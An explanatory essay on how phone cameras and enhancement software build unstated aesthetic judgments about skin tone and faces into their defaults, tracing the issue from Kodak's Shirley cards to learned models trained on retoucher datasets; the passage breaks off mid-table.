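# Silent value judgments in default automatic image enhancement

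## What does a phone do to a picture before anyone sees it?

Automatic image enhancement is any change software makes to improve a picture without the user asking for it. Phone cameras do this to nearly every photograph, and many apps and video platforms do it again afterwards. The software brightens dark faces, shifts colours, removes grain and sharpens edges. Some products also smooth skin or reshape features. A phone does most of this in the few seconds after the user presses the shutter, before the finished picture appears.

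A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. A value judgment here is a choice about what is good, normal or attractive that no measurement of the scene could settle. It is silent when developers build it into a default without showing it to the people it affects, including the person photographed, who may not be holding the phone or choosing its settings.

Switching off a phone's enhancement does not recover an original photograph, because there is no unprocessed original to go back to. In September 2026 Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, an opt-in camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro meant to prove that a photograph shows what the sensor captured. Even in this mode, the raw sensor values need significant processing to become a viewable image (Apple, 2026). The steps that Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes from the announcement include tone mapping, which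 compresses a scene's brightness range into the smaller range that a screen or print can show. The most literal photograph that Apple offers therefore still reflects somebody's decision about how bright things should look.

The image pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns sensor readings into a finished picture. People chose how each step behaves, and their decisions are of three kinds. A forced decision comes from a physical limit. For example, a room and the sunlit street outside its window can span more brightness than a screen can show, so some of the range must be lost. A corrective decision repairs an equipment error, such as noise (random speckle in the sensor's readings), and has a right answer, at least in principle. An evaluative decision, such as how bright a face should look in a portrait, has no right answer in the scene.

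*Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras* (Hasinoff, Sharlet and colleagues, 2016) is probably still the fullest public account of how a phone processes pictures, though it is ten years old. It describes HDR+, the system Google shipped in its Nexus phones. Hasinoff and colleagues complained that the algorithms in other commercial cameras were proprietary and hard to reverse-engineer. Google's engineers later published a paper on Night Sight, a low-light mode, and Apple's engineers wrote about how the iPhone camera recognizes skin and sky. For newer phones, outsiders mostly have to rely on reviews and marketing pages.

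### Sensor and exposure

When a phone takes a portrait of one person standing in front of a wall, its sensor records the scene with a grid of light counters, each behind a red, green or blue filter. Each counter produces a number, typically 10 bits long, that rises in proportion to the light it receives. Together these numbers form a mosaic with only one colour recorded at each point. A later step, demosaicing, estimates the two missing colours at every point from its neighbours.

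Before taking a picture, the phone sets the exposure, meaning how much light to collect and how much to amplify the signal. It bases this on the same raw frames it uses for the viewfinder preview. In HDR+, this step produces an overall exposure and an amount of tone mapping to apply later.

Google's team set exposure by eye rather than deriving it from physics. Over several years, it collected about 4,500 scenes and tuned each one by hand until it looked as natural as possible. When a user points the phone at something, the software measures the distribution of brightness in the frame, finds the most similar scenes in the database and blends their hand-set values. The team used this method because, in its view, good exposure depends on content. The sun can usually burn out to plain white, but at a beach sunset the rings of colour around it should stay visible, even if the sand goes dark.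 The software also gives more weight to the centre of the frame, and much more to any region where it detects a face.

A face therefore counts for more than its area. Most users would presumably agree with that judgment, but it helps only if the detector finds the face. In a 2021 announcement, *Pixel 6’s camera combines hardware, software and ML*, Google credited a new detection model with exposing photographs of people of colour more accurately, which implies that the earlier models did worse.

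### A face in front of a bright wall

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the weighting. Suppose that the wall has a reflectance of 0.80, meaning that it returns 80% of the light that falls on it, and fills 70% of the frame. The face fills the other 30%, and the same light falls on both. A simple meter scales the picture until its average brightness is 0.18 of full white, a traditional mid-grey. For a light-skinned face of reflectance 0.35, the average before scaling is

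0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.665

The camera multiplies everything by 0.18 / 0.665, or about 0.271, and the face lands at 0.35 × 0.271 ≈ 0.095. Screens do not use that number directly. The standard sRGB curve converts a brightness L (for all but the very darkest values) into a screen level of

255 × (1.055 × L^(1/2.4) − 0.055)

which puts this face near level 87 of 255. Now replace it with a dark-skinned face of reflectance 0.08. The average falls to 0.584, the multiplier rises slightly to 0.308, and the face lands at about 0.025, which is near level 44.

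The alternative is to meter only the face and bring it to 0.18. The table also includes a third rule, which ignores the average and sets a perfectly white surface to full white.

| Metering rule | Face of 0.35 | Wall behind it | Face of 0.08 | Wall behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the frame at 0.18 | 87 | 128 | 44 | 136 |
| Face at 0.18 | 118 | 172 | 118 | 255, burnt out |
| White surface at full white | 160 | 231 | 80 | 231 |

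When the camera meters on the light-skinned person's face, the wall gets brighter but keeps its detail. For the dark-skinned person, the camera has to multiply all brightness values by 2.25, which would put the wall at 1.8 times the brightest value the screen can show. The wall turns blank white, along with any pattern on it that has a reflectance above 0.44. Hasinoff and colleagues report a real example of this among their failure cases. In a scene with extreme contrast, their software exposed for a face and the interior and lost the detail in the bright open doorways.

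Face metering also puts both faces at level 118, although one reflects more than four times as much light as the other. A rule that keeps a dark face from being lost in shadow can also make it stop looking dark. How much to brighten the face is a value judgment, and the number 0.18 does not settle it.

In this scene, the averaging rule pushes the dark-skinned face down to level 44 by treating a mostly white frame as if it were an ordinary mid-grey one. No physical limit requires this, since in the third row nothing burns out and the two faces keep their true ratio.

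### Merging frames and removing noise

When the user presses the shutter, HDR+ captures a burst of two to eight frames, all at the same exposure, which is set low so that bright areas keep their detail. The software picks the sharpest of the first three frames as its reference, aligns the others to it and merges them all into one less noisy mosaic. Averaging N well-matched frames divides the variance of the noise by N, so eight frames reduce the typical error to about 35% of that of a single frame.

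Plain averaging leaves ghosts wherever somebody moved. HDR+ therefore compares small tiles of each frame with the reference, separately for fine and coarse patterns, and computes

A = |D|² / (|D|² + cσ²)

where D is the difference between the tiles, σ² is the variance that noise alone should produce, and c is a constant. When the difference is small next to the expected noise, A is close to zero and the software blends the new frame in. When the difference is large, A approaches one and the software falls back on the reference frame. A higher c gives less noise and more risk of ghosts. The engineers fixed the tuning factor inside it at 8, as a compromise.

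This step is mostly corrective. The expected noise comes from a physical model in which the variance at signal level x is ax + b, where a and b depend only on the amplification. But after merging, a second filter of the same form weakens faint patterns in the merged picture that could be noise. Hasinoff and colleagues made this filter stronger on fine patterns than on coarse ones, following a curve they tuned to maximize subjective image quality, so the amount of smoothing depends on someone's judgment of when a picture is smooth enough.

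The model also implies that the filter affects darker and lighter faces differently. Where photon noise dominates, the noise grows only with the square root of the light, so if the two people from the wall example stand side by side in one picture, the darker face has a signal-to-noise ratio about half that of the lighter one. Pores and freckles of the same relative contrast are then closer to the noise level on the darker face, and the filter will tend to remove more of them, even if nobody intended it to.

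### White balance

White balance is the colour correction that determines which surfaces look neutral grey or white. Light from a lamp is orange and light from a clear sky is bluish, and a sensor records the difference. HDR+ multiplies each colour channel by its own factor so that greys in the scene look grey in the picture. Described this way, white balance also sounds corrective, since a photographer can measure the right balance from a grey card placed in the scene.

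Google's Night Sight team chose to train its white balance model on photographers' preferences instead of the physically correct colour of the light. *Handheld Mobile Photography in Very Low Light* (Liba, Murthy and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team collected 5,000 images and had professional photographers mark the white balance they found most aesthetically preferable for each. The team argues convincingly that fully neutralizing the colours of a sunset or a night club makes the picture look unnatural, because the tint was the reason for taking it. But the model learned to reproduce those photographers' taste, and white balance changes the colour of skin along with everything else in the frame.

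In its 2021 announcement, Google also said that the Pixel 6 had an updated white balance that detects and corrects "inaccurate skin tones". To make these corrections, the software needs some standard for which skin tones are plausible, and that standard has to be supplied.

### Tone mapping and sharpening

The merged picture holds a wider range of brightness than an 8-bit image can show. HDR+ makes a darker and a brighter version of it, then blends them with weights that favour moderately bright pixels. This brightens the shadows, preserves the highlights and reduces contrast between large areas of the picture. Google's team capped the brightness ratio between the two versions at 8, because a higher ratio compresses the range more and makes the picture look cartoonish.

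Some loss of range is unavoidable, but less than one might expect. The team ran the exposure algorithm on 26,071 real scenes, and only 4% needed more compression than the cap allows. In the wall example, a version just dark enough to preserve the wall and a version bright enough to bring the dark-skinned face to mid-grey differ by a factor of only 1.8. A pipeline of this type could preserve both the wall and the face, but the picture would be flatter, and viewers differ on how flat is too flat.

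Night photographs have no correct rendering to aim for. Night Sight works in light as low as 0.3 lux, where human vision loses colour and fine detail, so a picture faithful to what a person there sees would be grey and indistinct. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the aim in such scenes as a visually pleasing image that also conveys darkness, often at the expense of showing exactly what people see. Liba and colleagues kept much of the shadow near black, as painters of night scenes have long done. They brightened the rest more as the light dimmed, from no change at 200 lux to a factor of 2.2 at 0.1 lux. They also raised colour saturation by up to 20%, which they say helps keep facial skin tones vivid, although no one present could have seen those tones.

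Sharpening comes near the end. The software subtracts a blurred copy of the picture from the picture, which leaves the edges and fine texture, then adds some of that detail back to the picture. This makes eyelashes and wrinkles crisper. The next step in HDR+ shifts bluish cyans and purples towards light blue and strengthens blues and greens generally. Hasinoff and colleagues openly say that this is to make skies and vegetation "look more appealing". This aim is in some tension with one of their four design principles, that photographs must be faithful to the appearance of the scene.

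### Different rules for skin and sky

All of these steps can treat the whole frame the same way, but since about 2021 phones have been able to divide it into regions. Apple published an article that year on scene segmentation, which means labelling each pixel by what it shows. The article described a network that runs on the phone and picks out sky, people, hair, skin, teeth and glasses. Engineers trained it on about 50,000 images with detailed masks for each category. The network produces a set of masks for each photograph, and other parts of the pipeline use them to determine what processing to apply where.

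The camera uses the skin and sky masks to adjust noise reduction and sharpening, to improve quality in what the article calls low-texture regions. In group shots of up to four people, it also optimizes contrast, lighting and skin tone for each person individually. Both steps rely on judgments made before anyone takes a picture. The first treats skin, like sky, as a surface without much texture, which is truer of a child's cheek than of an old or freckled one. The second assumes that each face has an optimum. Apple's engineers report the network's size, but they give no figure for the skin tone the camera aims for in each face.

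Masks also change the wall example. Software that can locate the face can brighten it without changing the wall, which helps dark-skinned people who stand in front of windows. But engineers can then no longer cite the background as the reason for a face's brightness. As phones get better at avoiding physical trade-offs, fewer of the decisions are forced, and more of them are about how a person ought to look.

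### Current phones

Descriptions of phones from 2026 mention the same steps. Google's Pixel 11 applies the company's standard processing by default. In *Camera Looks may finally fix the biggest sin of Google Pixel cameras*, Bhutani (2026) calls this processing aggressive, with artificially lifted shadows and details a bit too sharp for his liking. The phone's optional camera styles merge fewer frames and leave more shadow in place. Isaac Reynolds, who leads the Pixel camera team, told The Verge that the gap between what any two people want from their camera is growing dramatically (quoted in Gruber, 2026). His remark suggests that even the people who tune the default doubt that one best version of a picture exists.

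Google applies its portrait tuning, Real Tone, underneath whichever style the user picks. Google explains the need for it in the phone's buying guide, writing that people of colour have historically appeared washed out or lost in shadows and that Real Tone uses AI to adjust colour balance. DXOMARK's *Apple iPhone 18 Pro Camera test* (2026), a review by a commercial test laboratory, lists improved skin tones, a well-balanced trade-off between texture and noise, and wide dynamic range among the camera's strengths. Instruments can measure dynamic range, but calling skin tones "improved" depends on a viewer's preference, and DXOMARK says that it combines measurements with perceptual analyses. The industry takes scores like these seriously, and in 2016 Hasinoff and colleagues cited the same laboratory's ratings as evidence that their pictures were good.

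The Pixel 11 Pro can use a generative model to invent plausible detail in long-range zoom shots. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) reports that the feature works on animals and inanimate objects but does not modify people. Google's explicit exclusion of people is also a value judgment, and a cautious one, but it applies only to invented detail in zoom shots. The phone still makes its ordinary adjustments to the brightness, colour and texture of faces.

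### How a beauty decision can look like a technical one

The brightness of a cheek in the finished picture depends on exposure, tone mapping, the contrast curve and any mask that covers the cheek. Its colour depends on white balance and saturation, and its texture on merging, noise reduction and sharpening. Because these steps overlap, a team can make faces lighter or smoother by adjusting a setting with a purely technical name, even if no single component has that job.

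Noise reduction is the clearest case. If an engineer raises its strength only inside the skin mask, every face comes out smoother, and the engineer can truthfully log the change as "noise reduction". Deliberate skin smoothing, the core of most beauty filters, uses different algorithms, but the person photographed could not easily tell the results apart. Someone who can see the software's settings has a rough test. A filter that only corrects noise should treat a cheek and a patch of plaster alike if they have the same brightness and fine texture, because the sensor's noise does not depend on what the object is. If the settings for the two differ, the reason is something other than sensor noise.

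That reason may be a good one. Liba and colleagues gave faces extra weight when choosing how long to expose each frame, reasoning that viewers are particularly sensitive to motion blur on faces. Viewers may well be particularly sensitive to coloured blotches on a forehead too. But a justification based on what viewers dislike could also be used for removing freckles, and the physics of the sensor can't determine where to stop.

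Users are unlikely to notice any of this. One design principle of HDR+ was that photographers should get better pictures without knowing how the phone captures or processes them, and Hasinoff and colleagues reported that users were unaware that each press of the shutter took a burst of frames. Dedicated image-processing hardware in the phone produced the live preview, while separate software produced the final photograph. The two looked different, so the preview did not show what the finishing steps had done to a face.

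## How did light skin become the reference for colour photography?

Long before phones adjusted photos automatically, photo labs decided how faces should look. For decades they calibrated their printers with a Shirley card, a reference photograph of a model who was always a white woman until the 1990s. Kodak made the best-known cards, and labs around the world used them with Kodak printers.

Kodak's Shirley cards seem to have come out of an antitrust case. In the early 1950s Kodak sold almost all the colour film in the United States and printed the pictures too. In 1954 it agreed with the federal government to stop including processing in the price of film, and independent labs then needed a printer small enough for them to run. Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo tech division at the time, tells this story in NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014).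 His division developed the S5 printer and sent labs a kit for checking their prints. The model in the kit was Shirley Page, who posed for Kodak's new products. Technicians called every later model Shirley too.

### Matching one print to another

The kit contained a finished colour print and a negative of the same shot. NPR describes the negatives as "unexposed", but an unexposed negative would have held no image of Shirley, so Kodak had presumably exposed them and left the developing to the lab. The technician developed the negative, printed it on the lab's own machine and compared the result with Kodak's print. If Shirley's white dress looked yellow or her skin looked blue, the technician adjusted the chemicals, the timing or the printer's settings and tried again. Once the two prints matched, the lab ran customers' film through the machine. Labs processed hundreds of rolls a day, according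 to *Shirley Cards*, a radio documentary by 99% Invisible.

This is a good design for quality control because both prints show the same shot, so a difference between them suggests a problem at the lab. The technician doesn't need to know what Shirley looked like in person. If the lab's print matched Kodak's at every brightness and colour, it wouldn't matter who was in the picture.

In practice, technicians judged the match by eye, largely by the face, and a printer had only a few controls. They could change the overall exposure and the balance between three colours, but those settings could not correct the contrast. Suppose that a lab's process is 10% too contrasty, and the technician sets the exposure so that a light-skinned face of reflectance 0.35 matches Kodak's print exactly. A surface of reflectance R then prints as

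R′ = 0.35 × (R / 0.35)^1.1

The light face still comes out at 0.35. A dark face of reflectance 0.08, the same value as in the wall example, comes out at 0.069, about 14% too dark. If the fault affects only the blue part of the picture, the dark face loses blue and turns yellowish, while Shirley still looks correct. A card with both faces would have revealed the fault. A card with only the dark face would have moved the error to white customers, whose faces would have printed about 16% too bright.

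Many cards also had a grey scale and colour patches, so a careful technician could notice problems. But Jersson Garcia, who works at a Hollywood photo lab, described a simpler rule to NPR: "If Shirley looked good, everything else was OK."

Lack of time probably did more damage than small errors in contrast. A picture of a dark-skinned customer, or of anyone in unusual light, might have needed its own printer settings, but one-hour labs competed on speed and price. Everard Williams Jr., who worked in a one-hour lab in the 1980s, told 99% Invisible that the customers were "everybody" and that the job was to get the pictures out.

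### Lorna Roth's research

Most of what people now say about Shirley cards comes from Lorna Roth, a communications professor at Concordia University in Montreal, who interviewed staff at Kodak and at television networks in several countries. She published an academic article, *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, in 2009 and an essay in ZUM, *A Matter of Skin*, in 2016. Her interest began in 1995, when a machinery dealer complained to her that, however he calibrated a Kodak lab he had bought, dark skin printed muddy, ashen or so close to black that only eyes and teeth showed detail. Kodak's documentation contained nothing about variation in skin tone.

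Roth found that many cards carried the word "NORMAL", and she argues that they presented white skin as the norm. In Brown's thread *Kodak's Shirley*, on a forum for film photographers, Bob Shanebrook writes that Kodak made thousands of these negatives at "normal" exposure and at several levels of over- and underexposure. The label may therefore have described the exposure rather than the woman, though technicians still repeatedly saw it beside white faces.

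Roth's most famous finding concerns why Kodak widened its range of browns. In 1950s school photographs from Rochester, Kodak's home city, darker faces lost their features and lighter ones were overexposed when dark- and light-skinned children sat in the same frame. Parents complained, and Kodak discussed the complaints. But the executives Roth interviewed attributed the change to two sets of professional clients in the mid-1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company wanted its advertisements to distinguish milk, bittersweet and dark chocolate, and furniture makers wanted accurate stains and wood grains. Earl Kage, who had managed Kodak's research studios, told Roth that he knew of nobody in those years who had treated the rendering of black skin as a serious problem.

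The story is plausible, but it relies on what executives remembered decades later. Roth writes that, besides responding to the complaints about chocolate, Kodak wanted to compete with Fuji in Japan and sell more film worldwide. The first improved film she names, Vericolor III, came out in the early 1980s, well after the complaints. Kodak aimed it at wedding photographers, who had to photograph white gowns and black tuxedos together.

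Published dates for the first Shirley conflict. Roth's essay in ZUM and *Shirley Cards*, a page hosted by New York University, both put it in the 1940s, and the latter adds that mass production began in the 1950s. DeMoulin's date of soon after 1954 is more convincing for the cards that labs received. He was in charge, and before the settlement Kodak did the printing itself and had much less reason to send out kits. An older test picture may well have existed inside the company.

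Roth dates the multiracial cards to 1996 and 1997, which fits the NYU page and what members recall in Brown's thread. NPR mentions the cards right after Kodak's work with black models in the 1970s, which makes them seem about twenty years older than they probably were. The cards showed an African, a Caucasian and an Asian woman, all rather pale in Roth's view. Labs were slow to switch from the cards they already knew.

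The accounts also disagree about which film Kodak described as able to "photograph the details of a dark horse in low light". Rosie Cima, writing for Priceonomics, says the phrase referred to Kodacolor VR-G, which Kodak released in 1986. Roth attributes it to Richard Wien, who managed Kodak's research lab and used it in 1997 to describe Gold Max, a consumer film. Roth's version is more specific and probably the better one. She suspects that the horse was code for dark-skinned people, but nobody at Kodak confirmed this.

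### Physics or choice?

Roth argues that Kodak could have made its emulsions, the light-sensitive layers of film, more responsive to yellow, brown and reddish skin if anyone had seen the need. In her account, film worked well for the subjects its makers expected customers to photograph. She told NPR that most camera buyers in the 1950s were white, and that Kodak presumably saw no reason to plan for anyone else.

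Many film photographers find this absurd. One, a professional for decades, writes in the forum thread *White skin bias in old stock film* that if racially biased film had existed, photographers would have kept one stock for white people and another for black people. Tim Lookingbill, who worked in printing darkrooms in the 1980s, makes a more technical argument in cyanatic's thread *racial bias in color film* (2015). He says dark tones are closer to the point where film records only black, so mistakes in exposure or development degrade them first. He also links to Kodachrome pictures of black Americans from the 1940s and 1950s that he thinks look good.

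Skin alone does not use up the range, though Lookingbill is right about the physics. The two faces in the printing example differ by a factor of about 4.4, or just over two stops (a stop is a doubling of light). Another member of the *White skin bias* thread argues that properly exposed negative film could probably record every face in a mixed group, and that the detail disappeared in printing because paper holds less range than film. Someone printing by hand could lighten one face and darken another, but a high-volume lab had no time for that. It used one setting, and somebody had to decide whose face that setting would suit.

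Some anecdotal evidence supports this. A member of cyanatic's thread remembers that branches of Olan Mills, an inexpensive chain of portrait studios, produced flattering portraits for whichever ethnic community lived nearby, all on the same film. If so, skilled exposure and printing could overcome many of the film's flaws. Adding light alone was not enough. 99% Invisible gives the example of *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, a 1990s sitcom with a mostly black cast, which looks washed out because the crew overlit the set.

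The best evidence that Kodak made a choice comes from randrew1, a member of cyanatic's thread who sounds like a Kodak insider and describes the company's internal tests decade by decade. According to randrew1, Kodak definitely optimized its colour films for "pleasing reproduction of white flesh". In this account, the problem was colour rather than brightness. Customers liked vivid colours, so Kodak exaggerated them, which made all skin too red. The company then shifted the overall colour balance until white skin looked right.

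A toy model shows why this could not work for everyone. Let c be a colour's distance from grey towards red, with white skin at 1. The film multiplies c by a factor s, and the balance subtracts whatever returns white skin to 1:

c′ = s·c − (s − 1)

If s is 1.2, white skin stays at 1. Grey moves from 0 to −0.2, so it looks slightly cold. More saturated brown skin moves from 1.5 to 1.6, which is too red. randrew1 remembers this pattern of cold greys, lovely white skin and oversaturated dark skin. No single shift in balance can correct the greys and both skin tones, because the film has stretched the distances between them.

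A Kodak researcher who posts as Photo Engineer blames other companies too, recalling in *White skin bias in old stock film* that African American skin often looked distinctly purple on those companies' films.

Neither randrew1 nor Roth thinks anyone at Kodak meant harm. randrew1 calls what happened "a sin of omission", and Roth blames low awareness among designers. Their views are much closer than the angrier forum posts suggest.

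Kodak's defenders are also right that the company tested its film on dark skin, though perhaps not in the early years. According to randrew1, Kodak surveyed in the 1960s how different racial groups used film, began photographing models of several races in the 1970s and had a standard three-race test picture, the "UN scene", by the 1980s. But randrew1 thinks Kodak did not render everyone's skin pleasingly until the Portra films of the 1990s. Jim Lyon, who joined Kodak in the 1970s, told NPR that he started using black models heavily in the company's tests.

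Photo Engineer recalls test pictures with up to three skin types, designed so that one printer setting would suit them all. Photo Engineer posted one as an example, with the women's faces hidden. Another member replied that all three seemed to have nearly the same skin tone and that none looked African American. Photo Engineer, who was looking at a better scan, conceded it was not the best example.

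While Kodak ran these tests, the cards in the labs still showed white women, and they continued to for about twenty years. Testing a film on several kinds of skin does little for customers if the lab then adjusts its printer to only one kind.

How much the emulsion was at fault is harder to judge. Kodak later improved its browns, but the chemistry that worked in 1983 may not have been available in 1955, so the improvement doesn't prove, as is often claimed, that Kodak could have made it all along. None of these accounts gives measured colour errors for light and dark skin on the same film. The evidence for choice is much stronger for the cards, because Kodak could have photographed a darker-skinned woman for them without new chemistry.

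### Preferred reproduction

Kodak's engineers did not aim simply for accurate colour, because the colours viewers prefer differ from those measured in the scene, as experiments since the 1950s have repeatedly found. Rendering a colour as viewers like it is called preferred reproduction. Skin gets special attention because it is a memory colour, meaning people have a firm idea of how it should look even without the original in front of them.

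In 1962 Bartleson and Bray compared the colours people preferred with the colours they remembered. According to Siple and Springer (1983), people preferred the same hue for Caucasian skin that they remembered, and it was yellower than real skin. For blue sky and green grass, the preferred hues were closer to the real ones than to the remembered ones. Siple and Springer cite these results against researchers who treat memory and preference as the same thing. Hunt and two colleagues studied the same three subjects in 1974 and made the limitation to one kind of skin clear by putting "Caucasian skin" in their title.

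These results are a weak basis for a default that applies to everyone. They covered one broad category of skin, and later studies disagree about which skin colours people prefer, although they consistently find that preferred colours differ from actual ones (Zeng and Luo, *Colour and Tolerance of Preferred Skin Colours*, 2010).

Zeng (2011), in *Preferred Skin Colour Reproduction*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, tried to settle the question with new experiments. The first took place at a Hewlett-Packard site, with observers of mixed cultural backgrounds. Zeng took 12 test pictures, shifted the skin in each towards nine different colours and had the observers judge the versions. Their preferred colour averaged about 21 units towards red and 24 towards yellow on the standard CIELAB scale. The distance from grey, called chroma, is therefore

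√(21² + 24²) ≈ 32

Real skin was less colourful than that. Observers also roughly agreed on the hue of skin but disagreed more about its chroma, or how strong the colour should be.

Zeng then compared African, Caucasian and East Asian observers, using one picture of each skin type in nine versions. The East Asian observers preferred slightly less colourful skin in all three pictures. African observers liked the Caucasian and East Asian faces more colourful than the other groups did, and their preferences for African skin varied the most. Because there was only one picture per skin type, these results may reflect reactions to the particular photographs rather than tastes in skin colour. The nine versions differed in hue and chroma but not in how light the skin was, so Zeng's experiments don't support software that makes people paler.

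*Cross-cultural comparison of the influence of skin-color change on facial impressions*, published in 2024, found larger disagreements. Japanese observers rated reddish faces more highly on nearly every quality, while Caucasian observers associated yellowish faces with positive impressions. A company that tuned its cameras with only one of these groups could truthfully say that viewers preferred the result, even if the other group would not.

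These experiments also measured observers' opinions of test pictures. The person in a photograph may care more about looking like themselves than about matching a panel's average choice.

### What passed into digital imaging

Television engineers used live models much as labs used Shirley. Jan Kasoff, a former NBC cameraman, told Roth that a "Colour Girl" stood in front of the studio cameras while the crew used her skin to match them, and that she was always white. BBC engineers also used a live model to match cameras in their early colour trials at Alexandra Palace in London. *Television Flesh Colour* proposes a synthetic skin colour for the same purpose. Roth writes that by 2003 studios no longer needed the models, because they could balance digital cameras with light boxes and charts of black, white and grey.

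The light-skin reference also persisted in the cameras' electronics. In the early 1990s, American studios had trouble filming Whoopi Goldberg with pale guests because her skin needed a different camera setting from theirs. For a while, studios filmed host and guest with separate cameras. To solve the problem, a Philips team working with the Japanese company Ikegami built a prototype with two skin-tone memories, one for darker and one for lighter skin, about three decades before Google's Real Tone.

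The same team added what Roth calls digital cosmetics, which could reduce wrinkles, age lines and blemishes. Her description resembles the skin-detail circuits of broadcast cameras. An operator points the camera at a face and marks its colour as skin. The circuit then sharpens everything in that colour range less than the rest of the picture, so pores fade while eyes and hair stay crisp. The iPhone's skin mask does much the same thing without an operator. The similarity suggests that phone engineers may have borrowed the idea, but they could easily have arrived at it on their own, since sharpening a portrait makes pores more noticeable.

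The route from preference experiments to software is better documented. Zeng worked for Hewlett-Packard, which supported the research, and the thesis reviews the older studies before turning its own results into an algorithm. The software detects skin-coloured pixels and moves them towards a preferred colour. In its simplest form, such a rule replaces a skin colour c with

c′ = c + w(p − c)

where p is the preferred colour and w is the strength of the correction, between 0 and 1. If two people's skin colours differ by d, they differ by (1 − w)d afterwards. At a strength of 0.3, the software removes 30% of the difference between them. In Zeng's tests observers preferred the adjusted pictures, but the arithmetic means that a correction of this kind makes people look more alike.

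Zeng also built a version that uses face detection, which was more effective on skin colours "far off from normal skin colours". In many photographs skin looks this unusual because of a bad colour cast, and the correction helps, but in others the person's skin may really be that colour.

Zeng and Luo (2011), in *Preferred Skin Colours of Africans, Caucasians, and Orientals*, say their results are for tuning imaging products to different regions. According to Priceonomics, Kodak did something similar when it entered foreign markets, developing different emulsions to suit local tastes. Regional tuning is better than one global standard, but it still gives a dark-skinned person in a mostly light-skinned country a default tuned to the majority. Apple's published account of its skin processing does not specify a target colour, so a connection between this research and current phones is likely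 but unproven.

At least one Shirley remained in use after the move to digital. When NPR visited Garcia's lab in 2014, the Kodak software there included a Shirley from the 1980s, and the staff occasionally used it to set the machines back to neutral. The lab had also started making custom Shirleys from photographers' own pictures, so that each client got the skin tones they liked.

Roth describes digital imaging more generally as a continuation of what began with the cards, but some of her examples are only analogies. In 2009 a Hewlett-Packard webcam failed to track dark-skinned faces, and a Nikon camera kept showing Asian users a warning that someone might have blinked. No colour setting from a Kodak lab could have caused either failure. Roth attributes them to manufacturers testing their products on too narrow a range of people, which is enough to explain them and doesn't require the engineers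 to have known about the Shirley cards.

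## How does an enhancement model learn what looks better?

Zeng's skin correction contained a preferred colour that anyone with the code could look up and dispute. A learned enhancement model has no such preference written in its code. It is a neural network, and a training program adjusts its internal numbers until its output resembles examples of good pictures or gets a high score from a scoring model. In both cases, particular people decide what counts as good, by editing pictures or by rating them. Night Sight's white balance learned from examples, which were professional photographers' choices.

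### Five art students

The best-known examples come from the MIT-Adobe FiveK dataset, which Bychkovsky, Paris and colleagues published in 2011 with the paper *Learning Photographic Global Tonal Adjustment*. They gathered 5,000 raw photographs by various photographers. Then they trained five photography students from an art school to use the editing program Lightroom and paid each of them to retouch all 5,000. They told the students to produce "visually pleasing renditions, akin to a postcard". Instructions to edit for a newspaper or a family album would presumably have produced a different dataset.

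The students often disagreed, though usually not by much. On the CIELAB scale, black and white are 100 units apart, and viewers can just notice a difference of about 2.3. Two students' versions of a photograph differed by 3.3 on average and by 23.5 at most. In one example, the five versions range from a sunset mood to plain daylight, and according to the caption there is "no single good answer".

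Bychkovsky and colleagues also had viewers rank the retouchers on some of the photographs. They chose Retoucher C, who had ranked high, for their own tests. Much of their paper is about adapting the adjustments to other people's tastes, and they didn't propose C as a standard for everyone.

Most later researchers used only C's versions and ignored the other four sets. *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning of Parameterized Color Enhancement* (2020) calls this "common practice" and explains that C got the highest average opinion score. *Towards Unsupervised Deep Image Enhancement with Generative Adversarial Network* (2020) calls the students "experienced photographers" and treats C's versions as ground truth, the correct answers that a model is graded against. *StarEnhancer* (2021), published ten years after the dataset, describes its method as the first, to its developers' knowledge, to use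 all of the data.

*Image Enhancement Based on Pigment Representation* (2025) continues this habit with a model trained on 4,500 of C's versions and tested on the other 500. On that test, a model that reproduced Retoucher A's versions perfectly would score lower wherever A and C disagreed. The paper also uses PPR10K, a newer set of 11,161 raw portraits. *Neural Color Operators for Sequential Image Retouching* (2022) explains that each PPR10K portrait comes with a mask marking the person and with versions by three expert retouchers, which the paper treats as three separate targets. Having three versions is an improvement, but a model trained on any one retoucher's versions still learns one person's idea of how people should look.

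Phone makers mostly keep their training data private, so FiveK is better evidence about researchers' habits than about any particular phone.

### Learning to brighten a face

Gharbi, Chen and colleagues (2017), a team from MIT and Google that included Hasinoff, showed that a phone could apply learned aesthetic preferences with little computation. Their paper, *Deep Bilateral Learning for Real-Time Image Enhancement*, describes a network now known as HDRNet. It shrinks the picture to 256 × 256 pixels and uses this small copy to predict a coarse grid of colour adjustments. Each cell holds 12 numbers for converting a pixel's red, green and blue values into new ones. The software then finds the right adjustment for every pixel of the full picture, based on the pixel's position and brightness. On a Google Pixel, the network's predictions took 14 milliseconds, fast enough for a live viewfinder.

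HDRNet learns from pairs of pictures, a "before" x and an "after" y. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the network's output f(x) and the target:

loss = (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|²

This formula does not depend on where the targets came from. The team trained versions of the network to copy Google's HDR+ pipeline, several Photoshop filters, each of the five FiveK students and an operation that brightens faces. The face-brightening network learned to lighten the face and darken the background, as in its training examples. When the team replaced the layers that learn to recognize content with a fixed rule, the network could no longer locate the face properly and slightly brightened all skin tones, including the hands.

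The full network learned to find faces because that reduced the loss, without anyone programming it to do so. Someone decided that the "after" pictures should have brighter faces, but the paper treats the task as one more test of accuracy, alongside the Photoshop filters.

Among the five students, the average error in copying their edits was 7.4 for Retoucher B, 7.8 for C and 11.7 for A. Gharbi and colleagues found that B was more self-consistent and therefore easier to learn. A low error can mean that a retoucher was predictable rather than good. A company that chose its target style by how accurately a network could copy it would favour formulaic editing.

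### What training does with disagreement

Training on one retoucher avoids disagreement by ignoring it. Suppose instead that a developer asks many people to set the skin lightness in one portrait, on a scale from 0 to 100. In this invented example, 80% choose 62 and 20% choose 48. A network trained on all of their versions with squared error looks for the value x that minimizes

E(x) = 0.8(x − 62)² + 0.2(x − 48)²

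Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 48 = 59.2

Nobody asked for 59.2. It is 2.8 units from what the majority wanted, which they would barely notice, and 11.2 from what the minority wanted, almost five times the noticeable difference. Other rules give other answers:

| Rule | Lightness | Distance from the 80% | Distance from the 20% |
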